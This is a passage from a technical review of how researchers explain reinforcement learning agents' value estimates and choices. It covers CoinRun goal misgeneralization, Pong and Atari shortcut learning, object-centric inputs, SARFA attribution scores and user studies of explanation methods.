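removes that direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The researchers built $P$ into the weights of the next layer, so that the later layers no longer received the feature. Because each feature was nearly a single channel, this was much like disconnecting that channel. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed.

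| Version | Failed on a buzzsaw | Failed on an enemy moving left | Failed on an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent far worse at avoiding buzzsaws and no worse at avoiding enemies. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies increased collisions with those enemies and also with right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

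In the last row, making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points, while removing the buzzsaw feature raised it by 12.4, or about 39 per cent as much. By repeating the editing procedure, the researchers could reach about 50 per cent of the effect of invisibility before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so a contribution calculated from this feature alone may understate how much a buzzsaw matters.

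The researchers found these features through the value estimate, but the test measured collisions, which depend on the policy. The edits could affect both the policy and the value estimate because the two share every layer except the last. The test is strong evidence that the features detect what their labels describe, but it doesn't show that each contribution to the value estimate has the right size.

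### More levels, clearer features

The researchers found recognisable features only for objects, and only when the agent had trained on many different levels. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects from level to level but uses only a handful of visual patterns. This led them to the *diversity hypothesis*, that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training situations vary enough at the relevant level of abstraction. To test it, they used seven training-set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels, and trained two networks at each size. Two of the researchers independently judged eight features of each network, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table shows averages over the two networks at each size, and the feature judgements are also averaged over the two judges.

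| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99 per cent of its training levels, so success in training did not show which networks had memorised them. The value estimate of a network trained on 100 levels rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left, and the network's features concentrated on background objects.

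These results fit the hypothesis, but the researchers still called it highly unproven.

The scoring was subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge rated 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The judges could also partly guess how many levels a network had trained on from how smoothly its value estimate rose, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear.

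Another problem is that features lost marks for contributions from the background, which counted as not making sense. But a network that has memorised 100 levels may use the background to tell how far the agent has got. Some features with low scores could therefore be easy to understand but detect the wrong things.

Even 100,000 levels vary only in some respects. They all have the coin at the far end, so the agent can learn a lot about buzzsaws and platforms without having to distinguish the coin from the wall.

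### The coin or the wall

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on a slightly different version of CoinRun, in which the only reward is 10 for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. In the test levels, they separated the coin from the wall by putting it at a random place that the agent could reach.

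The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Although the reward was correct, they had learned a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts reward in training but isn't what earns reward under the rules.

It is hard to tell from the number of coins collected whether an agent is seeking them, because a coin is often on its route anyway. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and says that better avoidance of hazards might explain the whole difference. Without the baseline, a reader could easily conclude from the 59.13 per cent that the standard agent was seeking coins.

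Langosco and colleagues also measured the critic's output, so theirs is one of the few shortcut studies with direct evidence about value estimates. They compared the critic's average output on 950 pictures from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

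By the rules, the coin should account for nearly the whole estimate, because the agent can earn nothing without it. But removing the coin barely changed the estimate at the end of the level and made no difference at earlier stages. The end of the level alone could have been misleading, because the coin and the wall might each be enough to raise the estimate there, like the two ghosts that block one corridor. With the earlier stages included, the result resembles the third row of the table above, in which the wall gets all the credit. The average could still hide positive and negative effects in individual pictures that cancel each other out.

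Langosco and colleagues also made gradient maps of the critic, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. A viewer who saw the coin highlighted would probably conclude that the critic had learned what coins are for. The comparison with and without a coin is much better evidence, and it suggests that the critic had not learned this.

This is consistent with the 2020 study, in which a false coin raised the estimate by 3 points. The two networks had different designs and trained on different versions of the game, and collinearity allows networks to divide credit differently among features that occur together. The 3 points may also understate that network's response to coins, because an estimate of 95 per cent has little room to rise.

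Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. If the policy had followed the critic, the agent would have stopped there, but in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to predict reward from the wall, while the policy had apparently learned to go right. Explaining the value estimate by the wall would therefore be correct, but it would mislead readers about where the agent was going.

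Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were.

The problem was harder to fix in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues first put the reward, a piece of cheese, always in the top right corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese at varying positions within a region around that corner. These agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there.

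In another of their games, the agent earns a reward only by opening chests, and each chest needs a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. The surplus keys should contribute nothing to the value estimate, and fetching them lowers the discounted return by delaying the chests. The paper describes the agent's behaviour but doesn't give the critic's estimates for the surplus keys, and these keys would be a good test case for contributions by object.

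### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered that Pong agents can track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. They used SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can read directly. A SCoBot receives a list of objects and their properties, such as position, calculates relations between objects, such as distance, and learns a policy from those relations. The researchers then convert the policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

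In one Pong position, the tree based the agent's move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. The opponent's paddle follows the ball closely. Delfosse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between the vertical positions of the paddle and the ball over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable input.

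Making the opponent invisible while it kept playing reduced the scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary pixel-based PPO agents to about the level of random play. This is strong evidence that the agents relied on the opponent, because the ball was still visible.

An explanation of the value estimate probably wouldn't have revealed this shortcut, though Delfosse and colleagues didn't measure the critic. By the rules, the opponent's paddle should affect the estimate, since its position determines whether the opponent can return the ball. Large contributions from the paddle and the ball would both look normal. The shortcut would show up only if a researcher moved the paddle away from the ball and checked whether the estimate followed the paddle when it should have followed the ball. The two are almost never apart in ordinary play, where their positions have a correlation of 0.996.

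In this case, Delfosse and colleagues could fix the problem simply by removing the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects and retraining the agents. The new agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, about the same as the earlier agents' 17.2, and could also play against the invisible opponent. So the agents had never needed to see the opponent. But the researchers could make this change only because they already knew about the shortcut.

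### Agents that fail at easier games

Blüml and colleagues looked for shortcuts more widely by testing trained agents on simplified versions of Atari games. The table gives typical scores for PPO and IMPALA before and after some of these simplifications.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
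| Breakout | All bricks turn red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Freeway | All cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Freeway | All cars stop at the edge | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

In Pong, the PPO agent goes from winning easily to losing badly, while the IMPALA agent hardly changes. This suggests that learning Pong from pixels doesn't inevitably produce the shortcut. The agents differed in both network and training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

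The two Freeway rows show why it is risky to judge an agent from a single edit. In this game, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When the cars stopped in one arrangement, the PPO agent mostly failed and the IMPALA agent did slightly better than before. When the cars stopped at the edge, the results were reversed. A researcher who tried only one of these edits would have concluded that one agent understood cars and the other didn't.

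In Breakout, changing the colour of the bricks did not harm the PPO agent, but changing the colour of the paddle and ball ruined its performance. An ordinary DQN agent also kept its score with red bricks (123 before, 144 after), although *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that DQN agents could lose nearly all their reward when the bricks were recoloured. The results may differ because the researchers used different colours or tested the agents at different points in training.

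The failure in Kangaroo, which looks like the most dramatic, is only partly evidence of a shortcut. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue her joey, which should be easy with nothing in the way. But according to Delfosse and colleagues, punching monkeys earns more in total than rescuing the joey, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. Removing the monkeys takes away their main source of points. A critic that gave the joey a very small contribution would contradict the game's story, but not necessarily its rewards. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, their agents completed the level.

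A critic might still respond sensibly to stopped cars when the policy does not, since the two can learn different things from the same training, as they did in CoinRun.

### Does an object-only input remove shortcuts?

Showing agents only the objects isn't enough to prevent them from learning shortcuts. It removes irrelevant parts of the picture that they could rely on, such as the displayed score in Amidar, but the Pong SCoBots received only objects and still learned to follow the wrong one.

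*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* tests a less drastic version of the idea, which keeps the picture but blanks out everything outside the boxes around the objects. The network is still convolutional, meaning it processes neighbouring parts of the picture together. The researchers trained PPO agents on ordinary Pong with several kinds of input, with three runs for each, and then changed the opponent.

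| Input | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 21 | −4.38 | Not reported |
| Objects as drawn, on a blank background | 21 | 20.00 | 21 |
| Objects as plain white boxes | 21 | 11.25 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.25 | 21 |
| A separate layer for each type of object | 21 | 12.44 | 21 |
| List of object properties, no picture | 21 | −21.00 | −20.88 |

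Every agent had a perfect score in the ordinary game, so training performance again did not reveal the problem. The masks helped a great deal, although some averages are uncertain. For the white boxes, the confidence interval with the motionless opponent ran from −2 to 20. The list of properties, the purest object-only input, did worst.

The paper argues that the masks and the convolutional network together make the ball the natural thing to follow, because the ball bounces on the agent's paddle. That would explain the failure with the list, which doesn't show which objects are close together until the network works out the distances. It doesn't fully explain the failure with the whole picture, because that network was convolutional too. The masks can't have worked by hiding the shortcut, since Pong's background is almost empty and the masks leave the opponent's paddle in view. They may make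 the tiny ball easier to pick out, but the paper doesn't test this.

In River Raid, masking seems to have created a shortcut. The player flies a jet along a river and crashes if it touches the banks, which the masks blank out. The masked agents still scored about 8,000 points, as much as the agent that saw the whole picture. When the researchers straightened the river, the unmasked agent's score dropped only from 7,849 to 6,689, but the masked agents' scores fell to between 2,705 and 2,932. The masked agents had evidently memorized the river's course or inferred it from the objects along it.

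The banks cannot contribute to a masked agent's value estimate, because they aren't in its input. But the estimate may still depend on the banks' positions, through enemies or fuel tanks that always appear at the same bends. A list of contributions would credit those objects with information about the river and omit the banks.

Masks also don't protect against changes in how a game works. They kept agents' scores fairly stable when colours changed, but changing how the cars behave in Freeway still caused large losses. Blüml and colleagues later found the same pattern in 15 games, where agents with object-based inputs were insensitive to colour changes but most changes to the game itself still caused big drops. SCoBots with decision trees did best, losing less than 30 per cent in 9 of the games. The masking study, the SCoBots and the simplified games all come from overlapping groups of researchers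 in Darmstadt, so independent replication would be valuable.

Most of these agents also received nearly perfect object lists, which a tool read from the game's memory. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) replaced these lists with the output of an object detector trained on unlabeled pictures. The best average score fell only from 19.0 to 16.8 in Pong, but from 97.0 to 65.0 in Boxing, even though the detector found objects more accurately in Boxing. An agent that played from the whole picture scored 90.3 in Boxing.

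## Do contributions to value explain actions, and do they help people predict them?

An agent that compares Q-values chooses its action based on the differences between them, so an object that raises or lowers every value by the same amount does not affect the choice. The table shows two invented states of Ms. Pac-Man in which the agent can only go left or right.

| Object | Q(left), without → with | Q(right), without → with | Preferred move, without → with |
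|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 8 → 5 | 9 → 6 | Right → right |
| Cherry | 5.5 → 7 | 6 → 6 | Right → left |

The ghost changes Q(left) by twice as much as the cherry does, but only the cherry changes the move.

An object's *contribution to the difference* between two actions is its removal contribution to one minus its removal contribution to the other:

$$d_o(a,b) = \bigl[Q(s,a) - Q(s_{-o},a)\bigr] - \bigl[Q(s,b) - Q(s_{-o},b)\bigr].$$

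For left against right, the difference in contribution $d_o$ is $-3 - (-3) = 0$ for the ghost and $1.5 - 0 = 1.5$ for the cherry. Left is currently ahead by 1. Removing the cherry takes 1.5 from that lead, which puts right ahead by 0.5. In general, removing an object $o$ makes the agent prefer $b$ to its chosen action $a$ if $d_o(a,b)$ is larger than $a$'s current lead over $b$. With more than two actions, a researcher has to check each alternative, but this needs no extra runs of a deep Q-network.

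The best move's value is often only slightly higher than the next best's. In a maze, a wrong turn may add only two steps, one there and one back. If the rest of the game is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, the delay lowers the value by $10 \times (1 - 0.99^2) \approx 0.2$. An object that adds 0.3 to the value of one move can then determine the agent's choice, while an object that contributes several points to every move may have no effect on it. An error of 0.3 hardly affects a contribution of −3, but it could reverse the explanation of a choice that depends on a difference of 0.2.

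### Agents with a separate policy

The gap between value and choice is wider for A2C and PPO agents, because the critic outputs one number for the whole state and has no actions to compare. In the basic form of actor-critic training, each update changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\bigl(G_t - V(S_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t).$$

The first factor is how much the return exceeded the critic's prediction. The second is the direction that makes the action more probable.

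Suppose the agent goes left and right equally often in the ghost's state, and its average returns match the Q-values in the table. A good critic outputs 8.5 without the ghost and 5.5 with it. In both cases, going left is 0.5 worse than predicted and going right is 0.5 better. The ghost contributes −3 to the critic's output, but subtracting that output from the return removes the −3 before it can affect the policy. In training, the critic largely serves to cancel what all the actions have in common, so its contributions by object are a poor guide to why the agent prefers one action.

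After training, the policy selects actions without using the critic. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, agents ran straight through the place where their critic's value estimate was highest.

A researcher can explain such an agent's choice by removing the object and measuring how the policy's output changes, using the logarithm of $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi(b \mid s)$ in place of the difference between Q-values. Suppose the agent goes left 80 per cent of the time with the cherry and 40 per cent without it, and otherwise goes right. Removing the cherry lowers the logarithm from 1.39 to −0.41, so the cherry contributes 1.79 to the preference for left.

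Beechey and colleagues describe a variant of their self-driving car that follows the arrow on the sign and ignores the distance. The arrow contributes +0.5 to the probability of turning right and the distance contributes 0, but an observer can still use the distance to predict how long the journey will take.

### Scoring objects by their effect on the chosen move

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) criticise object maps and blurring maps for confusing a piece's effect on value with its effect on the choice of move. Their main example is a chess position in which White's best move is to trap the black rook and queen with a bishop. The white queen takes no part in the trap, but both kinds of map mark it as important because removing it greatly changes the value of every move.

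Their own method, SARFA (*Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution*), first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a).$$

Here $\hat a$ is the chosen action and $s'$ is the state without the object. A large $\Delta p$ means that the object raises the chosen action's share relative to the other actions. Puri and colleagues call this *specificity*. In the ghost's state, the chosen action's share is 0.73 with or without the ghost, so $\Delta p$ is 0. The cherry raises the share of going left from 0.38 to 0.73, so its $\Delta p$ is 0.35.

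The second part, *relevance*, penalises objects that rearrange the other actions. SARFA computes the shares again with the chosen action left out, and measures how much they change when the object goes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The score combines the two parts in a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

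$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

With only two actions there is nothing to rearrange, so $K$ is 1. The ghost scores 0 and the cherry 0.52.

The relevance part is harder to justify. In the same chess position, removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive but doesn't change the value of the chosen move. Puri and colleagues consider the pawn irrelevant, which is reasonable if the question is why the chosen move is strong. But someone who asks why White didn't play the other bishop move would want to know about the pawn, which contributes positively to the difference in value between the two moves.

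The penalty may also be mild. Suppose the chosen move is worth 2, two other moves are worth 1 each, and removing the pawn raises one of those two to 3. Then $\Delta p$ is 0.33 and $K$ is 0.75. The pawn scores 0.46, and it would score 0.50 if $K$ were 1.

SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Making every reward 100 times smaller would lower the cherry's score from 0.52 to 0.007, and making every reward 100 times larger would raise it to almost exactly 1, yet the agent would make the same moves. When rewards are clipped or rescaled, scores are therefore better compared between objects within one agent than across agents. The formula suits only objects that support the move, because an object that counts against it has a negative $\Delta p$, and Puri and colleagues define the score as a number between 0 and 1.

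### Chess puzzles with and without maps

Puri and colleagues tested the maps by giving 15 chess puzzles to 40 players of good club strength. Each puzzle came with either no map or one of three kinds of map.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Blurring method's formula | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Object map | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

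Taken at face value, the table shows that an object map is much worse than no map at all, but the paper's text describes object maps as marginally better than none. The introduction also claims that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25 per cent and cut the time by 31 per cent compared with existing approaches, but neither figure follows from the table. Some of the numbers or labels must be wrong, so the result for object maps isn't reliable until someone repeats the study.

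Even if the table were correct, it would not show whether the maps help people predict the engine's moves. Each map explained the move that Stockfish, a strong chess engine, had chosen. A map that marks only the pieces involved in the winning move may help a player solve the puzzle without teaching the player anything about how the engine plays.

A second test used 100 puzzles with a single correct move. Three experts marked the pieces that mattered to that move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA's scores reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning that a marked piece scored higher than an unmarked one about 92 per cent of the time. The AUC stayed at 0.92 when the researchers removed a randomly chosen irrelevant piece from each position. SARFA matched the experts better than object maps, blurring maps, or either of its own two parts alone.

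Expert agreement is a fair test of a map when the engine finds the right move for roughly the reasons an expert would give. The test would work badly for the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle, because experts would prefer a map that hid this shortcut.

### Can a program recover the move from the contributions?

Predicting the agent's move from the contributions alone tests them without relying on human judgement. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) turns each object's contributions into a vote. If a dot contributes more to going left than to any other move, it votes for left. This is a *behaviour-level attribution*, because it assigns each object an action instead of a number. The program counts the votes of all objects within a certain distance of the player and predicts the action with the most votes. A second version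 counts every object but gives less weight to distant ones. The *agreement* score is the share of states in which the prediction matches the agent's move.

Chen and colleagues compared three gradient methods, SARFA, and occlusion. Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with a fixed value, so it resembles removal. The table gives the best score for each game and the method that achieved it.

| Game | Nearby votes only | Method | Weighted votes | Method |
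|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, with object positions as input | 0.66 | Occlusion | 0.68 | Occlusion |
| Pac-Man, with an image as input | 0.37 | Occlusion | 0.31 | Occlusion |
| Space Invaders | 0.34 | Plain gradient | 0.31 | Smoothed gradient |
| Breakout | 0.46 | Occlusion | 0.33 | Occlusion |

Occlusion scored highest in three of the four rows. Chen's summary of the project in *Explanation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the measure λ-alignment and describes perturbation methods as significantly more suitable than the alternatives. The scores support a weaker claim, because even the best method usually failed to recover the move in every row but the first. A random choice among four directions would be right a quarter of the time, so 0.37 for Pac-Man with images is a small improvement over chance. The scores in the second column are also slightly inflated, because each is the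 best result across many distances as well as several methods.

Some of the failures may come from the voting. Each object gets one vote however much it contributes to the value, so three dots that each contribute a little outvote a ghost in the next square that contributes a lot. The Pac-Man scores in the table use only votes from food, not ghosts.

Chen and colleagues also compared contributions to the Q-values with contributions to the shares $P(s,a)$. Contributions to the shares gave higher agreement throughout. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that contributions to relative value explain choices better than contributions to raw value. Occlusion measured on the shares is the same calculation as SARFA's $\Delta p$, without the relevance factor $K$. SARFA never ranked first, so $K$ doesn't seem to have helped here.

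They also changed all the features at a given distance from Pac-Man at once and recorded how often the agent's move changed. Distant features had very little effect on the move, although some maps gave them high scores. A dot on the far side of the maze may still matter for the value estimate, since the agent will eat it eventually, but it rarely affects the next step.

Researchers can use the measure to track how an agent changes during training. Chen and colleagues applied it to four Pac-Man agents that won 0, 8, 49 and 90 per cent of their games. In the agent that never won, the votes of ghosts already matched its moves almost as often as in the better agents, but the votes of food did not. They conclude that the agent learns to survive before it learns to win. The votes of edible ghosts matched the agents' moves more often as the success rate rose.

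### Predicting Ms. Pac-Man's next move

Iyer and colleagues tested object maps on 40 people at the University of Pittsburgh. In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pac-Man twice, then saw three frames of an object map and decided whether the map belonged to the clip. In half of the 20 trials, the map came from another clip in which Ms. Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants couldn't answer from her position alone.

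Participants were right 61.0 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second. The paper reports t(39) = 3.10 with p = 0.04 for this improvement, but the two-sided p-value for that result is about 0.004. A zero is probably missing, and the evidence for learning is stronger than reported. The paper also overstates the evidence for another result, giving p < 0.001 for t(18) = 2.91 when the correct value is about 0.009.

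In the second task, participants watched a clip that stopped at a decision and had to predict the next move. After the clip, half saw the last three frames as ordinary screenshots and half saw them as object maps. The map group predicted 58.0 per cent of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5 per cent, which is not a significant difference. If the ± figures beside these averages are standard deviations, the true effect of the maps could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 9. Any overall benefit is therefore probably modest, but the study doesn't rule one out.

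The maps replaced the screenshots, so people with maps could see which objects raised or lowered the value, but not what the objects were or where the walls stood. Equal scores therefore suggest that the map contains about as much useful information as the screenshot, but they don't show whether people would do better with both. The maps had an advantage because they show contributions to the Q-value of the move that the agent is about to choose. They therefore depend on the correct answer, even though the viewer isn't told which move they explain.

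*CausalXRL* (2026) has a similar design for a strategy game. Participants choose among eight possible plans for the agent. One group can look back at earlier states of the game, and the other sees a small causal model of the agent's decisions but cannot look back. A difference between these groups would likewise reflect both the benefit of the explanation and the disadvantage of not seeing earlier states.

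In Iyer and colleagues' study, results varied widely across the ten test situations, which the average does not show. Screenshots were better than maps in test 2 (p = 0.027), and maps were better in tests 3 (p = 0.007) and 9 (p = 0.025). None of these differences would pass the strictest common correction for ten comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.005, but the overall pattern of differences between situations did meet that threshold.

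In test 9, Ms. Pac-Man was moving down and could continue or turn left towards a cherry. She continued down. Of the people given screenshots, 75 per cent expected her to go left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. Of those given maps, 60 per cent expected her to keep going down, because the map emphasised the dots below. One would expect a map to help most in a case like this. People who know the game predict what a sensible player would do, so a map can improve their predictions only when the agent does something else.

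### Maps, reward bars and too much information

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, the 2019 study that used a separate bar for each source of reward, is the most thorough comparison of explanations of value. It divided 124 people with no background in AI into four groups. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both.

At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four quadrants, which contained enemy or friendly tanks, forts and towns. The maps resembled removal contributions. A program deleted a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, changed an object's size or type, or altered an object's health by 30 per cent, and the map showed how much each bar changed, but not whether it rose or fell. Participants predicted which quadrant the agent would attack before seeing the explanation, so an explanation could help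 only with later decisions.

The explanations didn't help people much in predicting the agent's actions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. In four situations, at least 75 per cent of the people with no explanation were already right. In two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group scored no better than guessing. In three more, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. One of these three decisions was to attack the enemy with the least health, which people without explanations guessed easily, while some of those with maps and bars tried to take everything into account. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

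Participants who saw both explanations described how the agent worked significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Those who saw reward bars also gave better descriptions than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the effect of maps was weaker (p = 0.086). So an explanation can improve someone's general understanding of an agent without helping them predict its next action.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent often predicted heavy losses from attacking its own side, even after a move against an enemy. Yet it seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option. The researchers traced this mismatch to the agent's training with SARSA, an algorithm that estimates the value of the policy in use during training, including its random exploratory moves. Some of those moves hit friendly units, so the estimates were reasonable for the agent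 while it was exploring but too pessimistic once it was trained.

Watching the agent play would probably not have revealed this fault. When the agent expected similar losses from every action, all the values fell together and its choice stayed the same, as with the ghost at the start of this section. Value explanations may therefore be more useful for finding errors in an agent's predictions than for predicting its moves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports a randomised trial whose main task is fault-finding. The 70 participants, with or without an explanation, try to identify what in the surroundings caused an agent to act unexpectedly.

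### Recognising what the agent was trained to do

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify an agent's goal instead of predicting its next move. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and edible ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life quickly. Each of 100 participants saw explanations of single moments of play and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Random guesses would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

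| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% |
| Summary of the rewards expected in each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA map | 22.5% |

The second method explains a value estimate by splitting it over time. Most of its advantage came from one agent, whose goal was to lose a life. Participants recognised this agent 50.5 per cent of the time, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, they were close to guessing.

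With SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people who saw maps of the agent that tried to lose a life most often said that it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that viewers assume the network finds the same things important as they do. SARFA was at a disadvantage in this test because it explains the agent's next action, not its long-term goal. But people who use such maps to find faults in an agent do infer its goal, and in this test those inferences were no better than chance.

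Participants could not tell when they were wrong. Those who were very confident about a SARFA map were right 24.4 per cent of the time, and those very confident about the sentence, 20.8 per cent. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding of the sentence at 3.50 and of the video at 3.56, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. Ratings like the 5.11 out of 7 that people gave the Ms. Pac-Man sentences in 2020 are therefore weak evidence that an explanation works. Weak evidence is common in this field. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning in which only 16 included a study with users.

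The survey had no attention checks, and some participants said the task or the explanations confused them. It also didn't include signed contributions by object, which should suit this task better than a SARFA map. A nearby ghost should lower the value estimate of the agent that tries to stay alive and raise the estimate of the one that tries to lose a life, but a map without signs could highlight the ghost equally for both.

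## What do explanations by object leave out?

Even an accurate measure of an object's contribution can leave out much of what a player would want to know. If a ghost lowers the value estimate by 3, that number doesn't show whether the ghost would lower the estimate less if it were two squares further away, or whether the estimate reflects an escape the agent is about to make.

### Relations between objects

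Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is in a corridor with one open end. A ghost three squares away might lower the estimate by 8 if it stands between her and the open end, but by only 1 if it stands behind her. Removing the ghost measures its contribution correctly both times, but doesn't show that the difference comes from the combined positions of the ghost, the player and the exit. A screen with 20 objects has 20 contributions, but 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Measuring the interaction between two objects helps only a little, because it gives one number for the pair in their current positions.

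Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, show how much can depend on relations. They trained agents on 13 Atari games, using lists that give each object's type, position and velocity. In most such lists, a position is absolute, which means that it is a distance from a corner of the screen. Derstroff and colleagues also tried positions relative to the player,

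$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{player}},$$

and changed the velocities in the same way. The relations between objects survive this change, because $\Delta p_i - \Delta p_j = p_i - p_j$. The table gives typical scores on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1.

| Network | Absolute positions | Relative positions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, which processes each object separately and then compares them | 0.54 | 1.10 |
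| Simpler network, which takes the whole list as one row of numbers | 0.62 | 0.77 |

An agent that played from pixels scored 0.69, so perfect object lists were no better than pixels until the positions were relative. Much of the transformer's larger gain came from a few games such as Asterix, where its score rose from 10,848 to 213,542. In Pong, relative positions lowered its score from 18 to 13.

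The researchers then shifted the whole scene within the frame, which leaves every relation between objects unchanged. The transformer with absolute positions lost 50 per cent of its performance and the pixel agent lost 88 per cent. The agents with relative positions received identical input, so their performance hardly changed and their value estimates must also stay the same. For the other agents, a contribution measured in one part of the screen may not hold in another, even if the distances between objects are the same.

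In Pong, the type of position even affected which objects the agents needed. Hiding the opponent cut the score of the transformer with absolute positions from 18 to −20, but the one with relative positions went from 13 to 14. Both had trained on the same objects. (The pixel agents also kept their score of 17, unlike those of Delfosse and colleagues, so the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle doesn't appear in every set of training runs.)

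Derstroff and colleagues also built a simple game called Tag, in which the player chases a target among five distractors. The transformer made 22.4 catches in 500 steps when given positions relative to the player, 1.4 when given positions relative to a fixed landmark, and 1.8 when given absolute positions. All three inputs describe the same objects, but only the first gives the network the offset between player and target directly.

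This type of input also makes the player's own contribution misleading. The player's entry always gives a position and velocity of zero, so deleting it removes almost no information about where the player is, because that information is in all the other entries. The player's removal contribution could be close to zero even in a game where everything depends on the player's position.

The best remedy is to move objects as well as remove them. A researcher can put the ghost in each free square in turn and map the estimates, which takes one run of the network per square. Moving the ghost and the player together shows whether the estimate depends on the distance between them or on their place in the maze. It should depend on both, because a wall may separate them in some places but not in others.

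### Plans and look-ahead

A list of objects describes one moment, so it can't show a plan, which is a sequence of moves. The clearest evidence that a network can represent such a sequence comes from chess. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026) studies Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program whose network has one output for choosing moves and another, its value estimate, for predicting a win, draw or loss. Both outputs use the same 15 layers.

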